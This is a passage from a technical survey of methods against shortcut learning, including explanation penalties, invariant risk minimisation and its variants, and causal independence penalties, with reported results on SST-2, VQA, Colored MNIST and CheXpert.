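The penalty on top-layer attention raised agreement by 43 points on the attribution used in training. It raised agreement by 5.5 points on ALTI and hardly changed it on the other three methods not used in training. The penalty on rollout did not change even rollout much, because training had settled on a solution that did little to reduce the penalty.

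Ferreira and colleagues first trained a model on the explanation loss alone to find the lowest value it could reach. They then minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to that value. When they applied this constraint to rollout, agreement rose on all four outside methods, which is much better evidence that the model had come to rely on the marked words. When they applied it to top-layer attention, agreement on the outside methods still mostly did not rise.

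Greater reliance on the marked words did not make the model more robust. Its F1 score on reviews from other sources fell from 91.0 to 89.6 on Movies, from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp, from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDb and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon. It fell most on SST-2's own test set, from 94.4 to 91.1, so the constraint seems to have made the model a worse classifier everywhere, not specifically under distribution shift. The team suggests that the marks may miss words that help prediction, or that the constraint forces the model to process text in an unsuitable way.

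### Gains on new data

If the ordinary penalty does so little to the features, it needs another explanation for the gains that earlier work reported. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, evaluated many explanation penalties on BigBird in three ways:

- on datasets from other sources;
- on contrast sets, where people edit test examples to change their meaning, and a model passes only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right;
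- on sentences built from templates to test particular abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors.

None of the penalties significantly improved performance on the dataset used for training, but several improved it on other datasets. An attention penalty using mean absolute error, the kind that Ferreira and colleagues later studied, raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.2% on Movies and from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp. The share of IMDb contrast sets that the model passed rose from 73.9% to 81.3%. Results depended heavily on the choice of attribution, and several penalties on a separately learned attribution did worse than no penalty.

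These averages come from only three seeds, and the unpenalised model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With 15 seeds, Ferreira and colleagues found a gain on Yelp of 0.7 points instead of 2.7. They also found that a few poor runs accounted for much of the difference in averages. The penalty seems to have made such runs less common, which is useful, but they found no link between a model's agreement with the marks and its performance on other datasets.

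Their results cover only sentiment. Joshi and colleagues saw a larger gain on natural language inference, the type of task in MultiNLI. Penalising input-times-gradient raised the F1 score on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to 54.2. But the share of contrast sets passed stayed at about 16%, so the model was no better at classifying both an example and its edited versions correctly.

### When wrong marks work as well as right ones

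A penalty can also improve results for reasons unrelated to what the marks contain. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) demonstrated this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. The study used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that guesses from the wording of the question does badly in the test.

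Two methods, HINT and SCR, train models to be more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues used each method to train models with human cues, inverted cues that favoured the irrelevant regions, or random cues. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
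| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between kinds of cue were not statistically significant. Models trained on human cues also tended to get the same questions right as models trained on other cues, with an overlap of about 90%.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to a general regularising effect. HINT and SCR lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which weakened the learned link between question and answer. On VQAv2, where that link stays the same in the test data, both methods lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The team also replaced the cues with a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% accuracy when this loss was applied to 1% of the training data. Like spectral decoupling, the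 loss discourages confident outputs and needs no information about relevant regions.

The human cues did have some effect on the attributions, since models trained with them were better at finding relevant regions than models trained with the other cues. But even with HINT, only 30% of correct answers had their most influential region among the three that people considered most relevant.

### When correct marks do help

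Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, took up this challenge with a method that passes the random-cue test. Besides the ordinary loss, VisFIS has four terms. They train the model to

- answer correctly when it sees only the marked regions;
- spread its probability evenly over all answers when it sees only unmarked regions;
- give unmarked regions zero attribution;
- match its attributions to the human marks.

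The common answers for each type of question again differed between the training and test data. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT contain photographs.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

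The model did worse with random marks than with no marks, so the gain depended on the information in the correct marks. The gain was largest where the marks were exact. VisFIS also slightly improved accuracy on test data without the shift, which general regularisation had not done in the earlier experiments. HINT's loss did not significantly improve results on any of the three datasets.

To study when agreement with human marks goes with correct answers, Ying and colleagues measured faithfulness using two quantities. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted answer's probability when the model sees only the parts with the highest attribution. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those parts are removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.85 with only those parts and to 0.3 without them, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and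 high comprehensiveness.

Across four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, plausibility correlated with accuracy only when the explanation was faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer was about 90% at maximum agreement with the marks and about 12.5% at minimum agreement. Among the least faithful, accuracy barely varied with agreement. This correlation does not prove that better agreement causes better answers, but it explains why plausibility alone is a poor test.

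The team also proposed tests that hide or replace parts of the image to see whether a model is "right for the right reasons". They check whether the model is accurate when given only the marked regions, uncertain when given only the unmarked ones, and unaffected by changes to the unmarked ones. Measured on ordinary test data, the three scores correlated with accuracy under the shift at 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16. Ordinary test accuracy alone correlated at 0.86, and adding the three scores did not improve the prediction.

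Training can also inflate such scores. One comparison model was trained on images with random regions hidden, without using any marks. Its accuracy with only the marked regions visible rose from 48.8% to 73.6%, close to the 76.7% of VisFIS, but its accuracy under the shift was only 39.1%. Training on partly hidden images makes a model better at handling them, so a change to the input is a fair test only if it differs from the changes used in training. The findings are also limited because the models received features of detected objects instead of pixels, and the team tested only one kind of shift.

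### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of these tests require the user to know what the shortcut is. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect. They used bone-age, knee and dog-breed images with three artificial shortcuts: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

Attribution methods could find a visible shortcut when the tester knew where to look, but they also raised false alarms. The team scored how closely attribution maps for tagged bone-age X-rays matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but also between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that did not. They struggled with the blurred background in both settings. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but also missed the blur.

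An attribution map cannot point to a tag in an image that has none, so someone who looks only at such images may see nothing suspicious. In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts gave shortcut-reliant models a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any. Among participants who had heard about them, only the group given TCAV explanations clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2.

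Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, 100 with a shortcut and 100 without, and then trained a classifier to identify from an explanation which kind of network it came from. Given attribution maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut. Its accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, on images from the shortcut's class that did not contain the shortcut.

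This does not yet give a practical way to detect unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same planted shortcut, whereas a hospital with a single model has no such examples.

### Grading the explanation methods

Researchers can also use planted shortcuts to test explanation methods before relying on them. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red circles are left of a blue pentagon. One model's training images contained extra red circles in the wrong places, so it had to use the shapes' positions. In the other's, the total number of red circles on the grid was always the right answer.

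The shortcut model was 100% accurate on images where the shortcut worked and 49% accurate once extra shapes broke it. On questions that did not involve position, it remained at 100%. The team therefore knew from the models' behaviour how each one reasoned, and could check whether explanation methods for image-and-text models showed the difference.

The explanation methods mostly failed to distinguish the shortcut model from the sound one. MultiViz placed about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both models, and MultiSHAP placed more there for the shortcut model (68.9%) than for the sound one (61.6%). That result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a model that counts red circles does use the red circles. Attribution to the blue pentagon and the words "left of" would be a better sign of sound reasoning. EMAP, which estimates how much a prediction depends on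 combining image and text, should have risen as questions required more spatial relations, but it fell. These results come from one architecture and artificial images, so they may not apply to other explanation methods or to photographs.

### A test procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure for an explanation penalty:

1. **Train controls.** Train models without the penalty, with the correct masks, and with random masks of the same number and size. Choose λ with equal care for each, and use enough seeds to see the variation between runs. The 15 seeds on SST-2 gave a different picture from the earlier three.
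2. **Compare behaviour under a shift.** Test all the models on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and report accuracy on the training data and on unshifted test data as well. If random masks help as much as correct ones, the penalty is acting as a general regulariser.
3. **Intervene directly.** Add, remove or swap the shortcut while keeping the core feature fixed, and count how many predictions change. Then change the core feature while keeping the shortcut fixed. The first change should have little effect on the predictions and the second a large one. Any replacement for missing parts should differ from those used in training.
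4. **Use held-out attribution methods.** Measure agreement with human marks using methods that played no part in training. Check first that each method can distinguish a model with a planted shortcut from one without it.
5. **Search for other shortcuts.** Use SpRAy or a similar method to suggest candidates, ideally together with someone who knows how the data were collected, and test each candidate by intervention.

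## Penalties for behaving differently across environments

Explanation penalties require someone to notice the shortcut and mark it, whereas environment penalties require only a record of where each example came from, such as which hospital took each X-ray. If a feature's link to the label differs between hospitals, training can penalise reliance on that feature even if nobody has identified it.

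### One best predictor for every environment

The idea comes from a statistical method for finding causes, invariant causal prediction. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that the target Y follows the same rule in every environment:

Y = g(X_S, ε),

where X_S is some subset of the input variables and ε is random noise that is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere. The inputs may vary between environments in any way. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption as long as no environment interferes with Y itself. The method tests every subset of the inputs, keeps the subsets for which one rule seems to fit all environments, and reports only the variables that these subsets share. If the environments barely differ, many subsets pass and the method may report nothing, but it rarely names a false cause.

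Such a search is impractical for images, because the number of subsets doubles with every added variable and single pixels are not meaningful causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore train a network to find features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. They illustrate the goal with a core variable X₁ and a shortcut X₂ that is a consequence of Y:

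- X₁ is random with variance v.
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance v.
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

Suppose v is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictors are then:

| Inputs used | Best weights, v = 10 | Best weights, v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, which predicts Y more accurately in both environments. Only the regression on X₁ has the same weights in both, and it keeps working if X₂ stops following Y.

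### The loss of invariant risk minimisation

In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the network consists of a representation and a classifier on top of it, and the classifier has to be the best possible one for that representation in every environment at once. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues approximate it with a loss called IRMv1:

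Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂/∂w Rᵉ(w · Φ), at w = 1)² ].

- Rᵉ(Φ) is the risk, meaning the average loss, in environment e. Φ now stands for the output of the whole network.
- w is a single number that multiplies the output. It stays at 1 and only serves to define the derivative.
- The derivative measures how the risk would change if all outputs became slightly larger or smaller. It is zero when the current scale is already the best one for that environment.
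- λ is the strength of the penalty.

With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is the average of (Φ − Y) · Φ. In the example above, the only two linear predictors that make it zero in both environments are the one that outputs X₁ and the one that always outputs zero. The zero predictor has twice the risk, so a large enough λ leads to X₁.

A more obvious penalty would measure the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because it jumps at the solution they want, whereas the derivative changes smoothly. As the representation shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, but once X₂ disappears, the weight no longer matters.

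### Matching risks, gradients or features

V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, penalises the variance of the risks across environments. Suppose the loss is the mean risk plus 10 times the population variance, and training has to choose between two models:

| Model | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Mean | Variance | Mean + 10 × variance |
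|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Core | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training would choose the shortcut model, which has the lower mean risk. V-REx chooses the core model for any λ above 2. (The original loss adds the risks instead of averaging them, which raises this threshold to 4.)

Equal risks matter because differences between the training environments can grow after deployment. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and nothing else differs. A fixed model's risk changes linearly with this percentage, so if it fell to 10% after deployment, the shortcut model's risk would be 1.8, while the core model's would still be 0.32. Group DRO, which trains on the worst-off group or environment, protects only against mixtures of the training environments.

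V-REx fails when some environments are noisier than others. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the correct predictor has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A model that outputs X₂ has an error of 1 in both, so it has a lower V-REx objective at every λ. IRMv1 does not have this problem, because rescaling X₂ would still reduce that model's error in each environment.

Fishr compares gradients instead of risks. Each training example has its own gradient, which indicates how that example would change the weights. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute the variance of these gradients within each environment, separately for every weight, and penalise

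(1/E) · Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖²,

where vₑ is the list of variances in environment e, v̄ is its average over environments, and E is the number of environments. For the bias of the final layer, an example's gradient is its prediction error, so matching the variances amounts to matching squared errors, much as V-REx does. For the other weights in that layer, the gradient is the error multiplied by a feature, so the errors also have to match among examples where that feature is strong. The gradient variance also approximates the curvature of the loss, which Fishr thereby makes similar across environments. Applied only to the final layer of a ResNet-50, it added 2.7% to the training time on one dataset.

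CORAL ("correlation alignment") compares the features themselves. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, used the loss

‖C_A − C_B‖² / 4d²,

where C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of d features in two environments and the norm adds up the squared entries. They designed it for adapting a network to a new environment with unlabelled data, but it can also compare training environments. On its own, the loss would be zero if the network mapped every image to the same point, so it has to accompany the ordinary loss.

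| Method | What has to match across environments | Uses labels |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The best scale for the network's output | Yes |
| V-REx | The average loss | Yes |
| Fishr | The variance of the gradients | Yes |
| CORAL | The variances and correlations of the features | No |

Because CORAL ignores labels, it can fail to penalise a shortcut. If half the images are red in both environments, a representation that contains only colour has the same covariance in both, no matter how much the link between colour and label changes. CORAL can also penalise a core feature whose frequency varies, such as a disease that is more common at one hospital.

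### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test whether a method can ignore a shortcut that predicts the label better than the core feature does. They construct each image in four steps:

1. Give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%. Even a perfect reader of digits can now reach only 75% accuracy.
3. Set the colour equal to the final label, then flip it with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
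4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

A model that uses only colour therefore scores 80% and 90% in training but 10% in the test. In the original experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test. Ramé and colleagues later repeated the comparison, with the settings that had been best for IRMv1, and also tested each network on grey digits:

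| Method | Training | Test, colour reversed | Test, grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRMv1 | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |

The ordinarily trained network classified grey digits as well as any of the others, so it had learned the shape but relied more on colour. Fishr can overcorrect for this. Applying it only to the layers below the classifier gave an accuracy of 65.6% in training, 70.0% on grey digits and 73.8% with reversed colours, which suggests that the network had begun to use colour slightly in the opposite direction.

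These scores depend on information that a designer would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original settings for IRMv1 were chosen by a random search that took accuracy in the test environment into account. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports accuracies of 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx on a benchmark version of Colored MNIST where tuning used only the training environments.

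The results also depend on the design of the data. The same paper varied how often particular classes, digits or shades of colour appeared in each training environment. At strong imbalances, none of 340 random settings of IRM beat guessing. V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three kinds of imbalance, so it was more robust but still hard to tune. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another set of coloured digits, with two colours per class in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60, and found no improvement over ordinary training. If the classes shared no colours, colour identified the class in both environments, and no invariance penalty could have excluded it.

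### Too few environments

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that IRM's success can depend on how these two numbers compare. In their model, each feature is the label (+1 or −1) times a mean, plus normally distributed noise. The core features have the same means in every environment, while the shortcuts' means vary. If the representation is linear, IRM recovers the predictor that uses only the core features if and only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions.

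IRM can fail to reject shortcuts when their changes cancel out across the training environments. Suppose two shortcuts have means of 1 and 2 at one hospital and 2 and 1 at another, and all noise has variance 1. Their sum has a mean of 3 at both hospitals, so it appears invariant and IRM does not reject it. A classifier that uses the sum is right 98.3% of the time at each hospital, compared with 84.1% for a core feature with a mean of 1. If the means of both shortcuts change sign at a new hospital, the classifier's accuracy falls to 1.7%. A third training hospital where both means are 2 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 4.

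Photographs may contain hundreds of shortcuts, but few datasets have that many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but each experiment had a simple, known structure.

Theory from 2025 and 2026 clarifies what the environments have to provide:

- They have to differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, for environments that differ only in how the shortcuts shift with the label, that no amount of data can separate the core features from the shortcuts if this shift is the same everywhere.
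- Omissions and additions both have to show up. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that the true set of features is identifiable if leaving out a core feature breaks the invariance, adding a shortcut breaks it, and no shortcut can exactly compensate for a missing core feature.
- The smallest invariant set is not always the right one. Under certain conditions on the environments, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes of the label are the only minimal invariant set, meaning one that stops being invariant if it loses a variable. But *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples with two features in which two environments leave two candidates, the first feature alone or both together. Adding a third environment rules out the pair in one example and the single feature in another.

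### Predictors that only appear invariant

Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can accept a predictor that is not invariant. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. For each predictor, the table gives the strength of the output in the direction that shape indicates and the loss, which is half the squared error.

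| Predictor | Output if shape and colour agree | Output if they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors classify by shape, but colour affects confidence even more under IRMv1 than under ordinary training. This is possible because the penalty depends on only one derivative per environment. In the first training environment, the best outputs would be 0.95 when shape and colour agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The IRMv1 predictor is slightly too confident in one case and not confident enough in the other, and these errors cancel in the derivative. They cancel in the second environment too. Adding environments where colour disagrees in less than 28% of cases does not change the solution.

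The same problem appeared, less severely, with neural networks on Colored MNIST images with these flip rates. IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, not worse.

A very large λ is also risky when data is limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the flip rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. No useful predictor then satisfied the linear constraint exactly, and the solution was a predictor that outputs zero for every input. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like the same collapse in practice. With one of two training procedures, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on two versions of Colored MNIST, the same as a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 50%. On one version, the other procedure lowered this to 0.47. The paper's alternative "reciprocal" penalty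 reached 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a model set up to use the right feature. On the other version, it improved the loss only from 0.69 to 0.64.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more general failure for nonlinear representations. They construct a network that uses only core features near the training data and all features elsewhere. With 100 shortcut dimensions, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than four in a million training examples, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. But in an environment whose shortcuts are far from those in training, almost all examples fall outside the region where the network uses only core features. If the shortcuts' relationship to the label also reverses strongly enough, the network's accuracy is close to zero. Similar results hold for V-REx and related penalties. The proof does not show that training would find such a network.

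### Networks that fit every example

Large networks can make environment penalties vanish by memorising the training data. With the usual classification loss, the derivative in IRMv1 is the average of

−m / (1 + eᵐ),

where m is an example's margin. At m = 10, this is −0.0005. Once a network has fitted every example with a large margin, the derivative is therefore close to zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses. The risks are also close to zero, so they hardly vary, and so are the gradients that Fishr compares. CORAL does not depend on the loss and would still have an effect.

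Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that invariance would help when a network has more weights than examples, because such networks tend to learn shortcuts that need only small weights. The penalty can only help if it takes effect before the network has fitted the data, or if something else prevents a complete fit. This matters for pretrained models, which are often large enough to memorise a small dataset during fine-tuning. Researchers have begun to apply IRM to such models. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) uses it to edit a model that handles both images and text, which means correcting particular outputs after training.

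### Inferring the environments

Many datasets have no environment labels. EIIL, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), creates them using an ordinarily trained model. It gives each example a probability of belonging to each environment, adjusts these probabilities so that the model violates invariance as much as possible, and then trains an invariant model on the resulting environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) gives a fuller account of the method and recommends it for fairness problems where nobody has recorded the demographic groups.

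If violation is measured by the IRMv1 penalty, the formula above roughly predicts the split. Examples with positive and negative margins pull the derivative in opposite directions, so the strongest violation comes from separating the examples that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. On Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour is right when colour matches the label, so colour matches the label in every image of one inferred environment and in none of the other. Shape still matches the label in 75% of images in both environments, because its errors are independent of colour's. An invariant learner can therefore reject colour even more easily than with the original environments.

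If the first model relied on the core feature instead, the same procedure discards it, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment where colour was the stable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that splitting data on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance a designer wants to find.

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring the environments and training the invariant model, so that each step can correct the other. The result then depends less on the first model, but the method still needs an assumption about which feature is stable.

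## Penalties built from causal knowledge and edited inputs

Environment penalties identify unstable features by comparing parts of the data. A designer who already suspects a particular shortcut can target it more directly. If the training data record the shortcut's value for each example, a penalty can make the network's output statistically independent of that value. If a tool can change the shortcut in an input, training can penalise any difference between the predictions before and after the change.

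### Predictions that ignore the shortcut

Developers often test a text classifier by changing an irrelevant word, such as "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review, and checking whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property behind such tests. Let Z be the shortcut, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

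f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In Waterbirds, X(land) and X(water) would be the same bird on two backgrounds. If Z is a person's race or sex, the property is the same as counterfactual fairness.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each input, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore show that an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z, which we can test on ordinary data. Depending on the causal structure, this independence must hold across the whole dataset or only among examples with the same label.

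### Independence overall or within each label

In bird photographs, the label causes the input, because the species determines what the bird looks like. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, 90% of each type appear on a matching background, and a model recognises every bird by its shape. It predicts "waterbird" for 90% of the images with water and 10% of those with land. Its predictions are therefore statistically dependent on the background, although the model does not use the background. Among waterbirds, it predicts "waterbird" every time on either background. The correct requirement is therefore that predictions be independent of the background within each label.

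The input can also cause the label. Suppose the task is to predict from the text of a product review whether shoppers will vote it helpful, and the shortcut is whether the review is positive. Book reviews may be more positive than others, and book buyers may also vote more generously. To simplify, let all book reviews be positive and all other reviews negative. Half of each kind are detailed, and a review gets enough votes if it is detailed or about a book. A model that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews ignores sentiment and gives these results:

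| Reviews | Predicted helpful, positive reviews | Predicted helpful, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Only those voted helpful | 50% | 100% |

A negative review must be detailed to be voted helpful, whereas a positive one may be voted helpful because of the book buyers. The correct requirement here is independence overall, and a penalty applied within each label would penalise a model that is working correctly.

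Veitch and colleagues prove the general rule:

| How the data arose | Where predictions must be independent of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Within each label |
| The input causes the label, and a common cause links the shortcut to the label | Overall |
| The input causes the label, and the choice of examples links the shortcut to the label | Within each label |

The last row also requires that, given the shortcut and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input carries no information about the label. Under somewhat stricter conditions, the paper proves that the invariant model with the lowest training loss remains the best invariant model when the link between shortcut and label changes.

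### The maximum mean discrepancy

A penalty needs a number for how far the network is from independence. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions P and Q, such as the network's features on water and on land backgrounds. It is the largest difference in average that any function ω from a chosen class can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω of [average of ω under P − average of ω under Q].

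With the usual class, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training can estimate its square from pairs of examples:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are features of examples with one shortcut value, and b and b′ are features of examples with the other. The function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2γ²) measures similarity, which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Suppose each image has a single feature, with values −1 and 1 for two images on water and 0 for both images on land. Both groups average 0, but with γ = 1 the formula gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35 because their spreads differ.

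Veitch and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty with the language model BERT. In one experiment, BERT predicted the scores of clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a shortcut. With the best version of the within-label penalty, the kind that matches the causal structure, reversing this shortcut changed the predicted label for only 1.4% of reviews. The figure was 2.8% with the best version of the overall penalty, which also reduced accuracy much more.

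Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, also study data in which the label causes the input, but they penalise dependence overall. They make this valid by first giving each example with label y and shortcut value v the weight

u = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v).

In the example with 90% matching backgrounds, each matching image gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and each mismatched image gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the label, so a model that recognises birds perfectly also satisfies overall independence. The training loss is the weighted average loss plus λ times the weighted MMD². Makar and colleagues suspect that the within-label version is harder to estimate because it splits each small training batch into four groups.

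They tested the methods on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as a shortcut for pneumonia. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Test data with the same link to sex | Test data with no link to sex |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| L2 penalty and weighting | 0.86 | 0.69 |
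| Overall MMD, no weighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Within-label MMD | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Overall MMD and weighting | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weighting alone produced about half the improvement from 0.62 to 0.75, and the MMD penalty produced the rest.

A network can also overfit the MMD, so that its features look independent of the shortcut on the training data but not on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore discard every model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

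### When the assumed graph is wrong

Suppose a designer penalises overall dependence between the prediction and the background, without weighting the bird images. The penalty then favours models that predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, but a perfect model predicts it for 90% of images with water and 10% of those with land. The network can close this gap by recognising birds less well, or by treating water as evidence against a waterbird, which is still reliance on the background but in the opposite direction.

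That may explain why, in experiments by Veitch and colleagues, the overall penalty made BERT more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives in product reviews where the label caused the text. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty did not. The correct penalty also failed when it was too strong, because the model then gave every input the same label.

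Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence requirement is valid for every causal structure. They compared several requirements on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in which the lighting was linked to toy type. The correct requirement was independence within each label and environment, because the environments contained different toys.

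| Features must be independent of lighting | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| No requirement (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

Even the wrong requirements improved on ordinary training, but Kaur and colleagues chose the settings on validation data that resembled the test data. When they raised λ, accuracy under a wrong requirement fell below 40%. A designer without such validation data would have little warning of this drop. Nor can the designer always infer the right structure from the training data, so someone usually has to know how the shortcut became linked to the label.

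### Independence is weaker than invariance

A model can pass the correct independence test and still depend on the shortcut. Suppose each input contains a background (the shortcut) and a random bit, both 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 when they differ. It outputs 1 for half the inputs on either background, so its output is independent of the background, but changing the background while keeping the bit fixed always changes the output.

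*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum rate at which predictions stay the same when the shortcut changes. It also proves that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that the shortcut does not affect, so if the shortcut affects every input, only constant functions are invariant.

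"Almost all" allows exceptions for data with special structure. For example, a digit's colour affects the value of every coloured pixel, but its shape can still be recovered. The penalties also reduced sensitivity to edits in the BERT experiments. Still, a low MMD is not evidence of invariance by itself, and a designer who can edit the shortcut should test the model on edited inputs.

### Matching estimated causal effects

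Independence penalties require the designer to name the shortcut. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, ask only for a list of attributes, such as the colour and rotation of a digit, and estimate which of them matter. (In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, people sort the features by hand.) The effect of a yes-or-no attribute a on the label is

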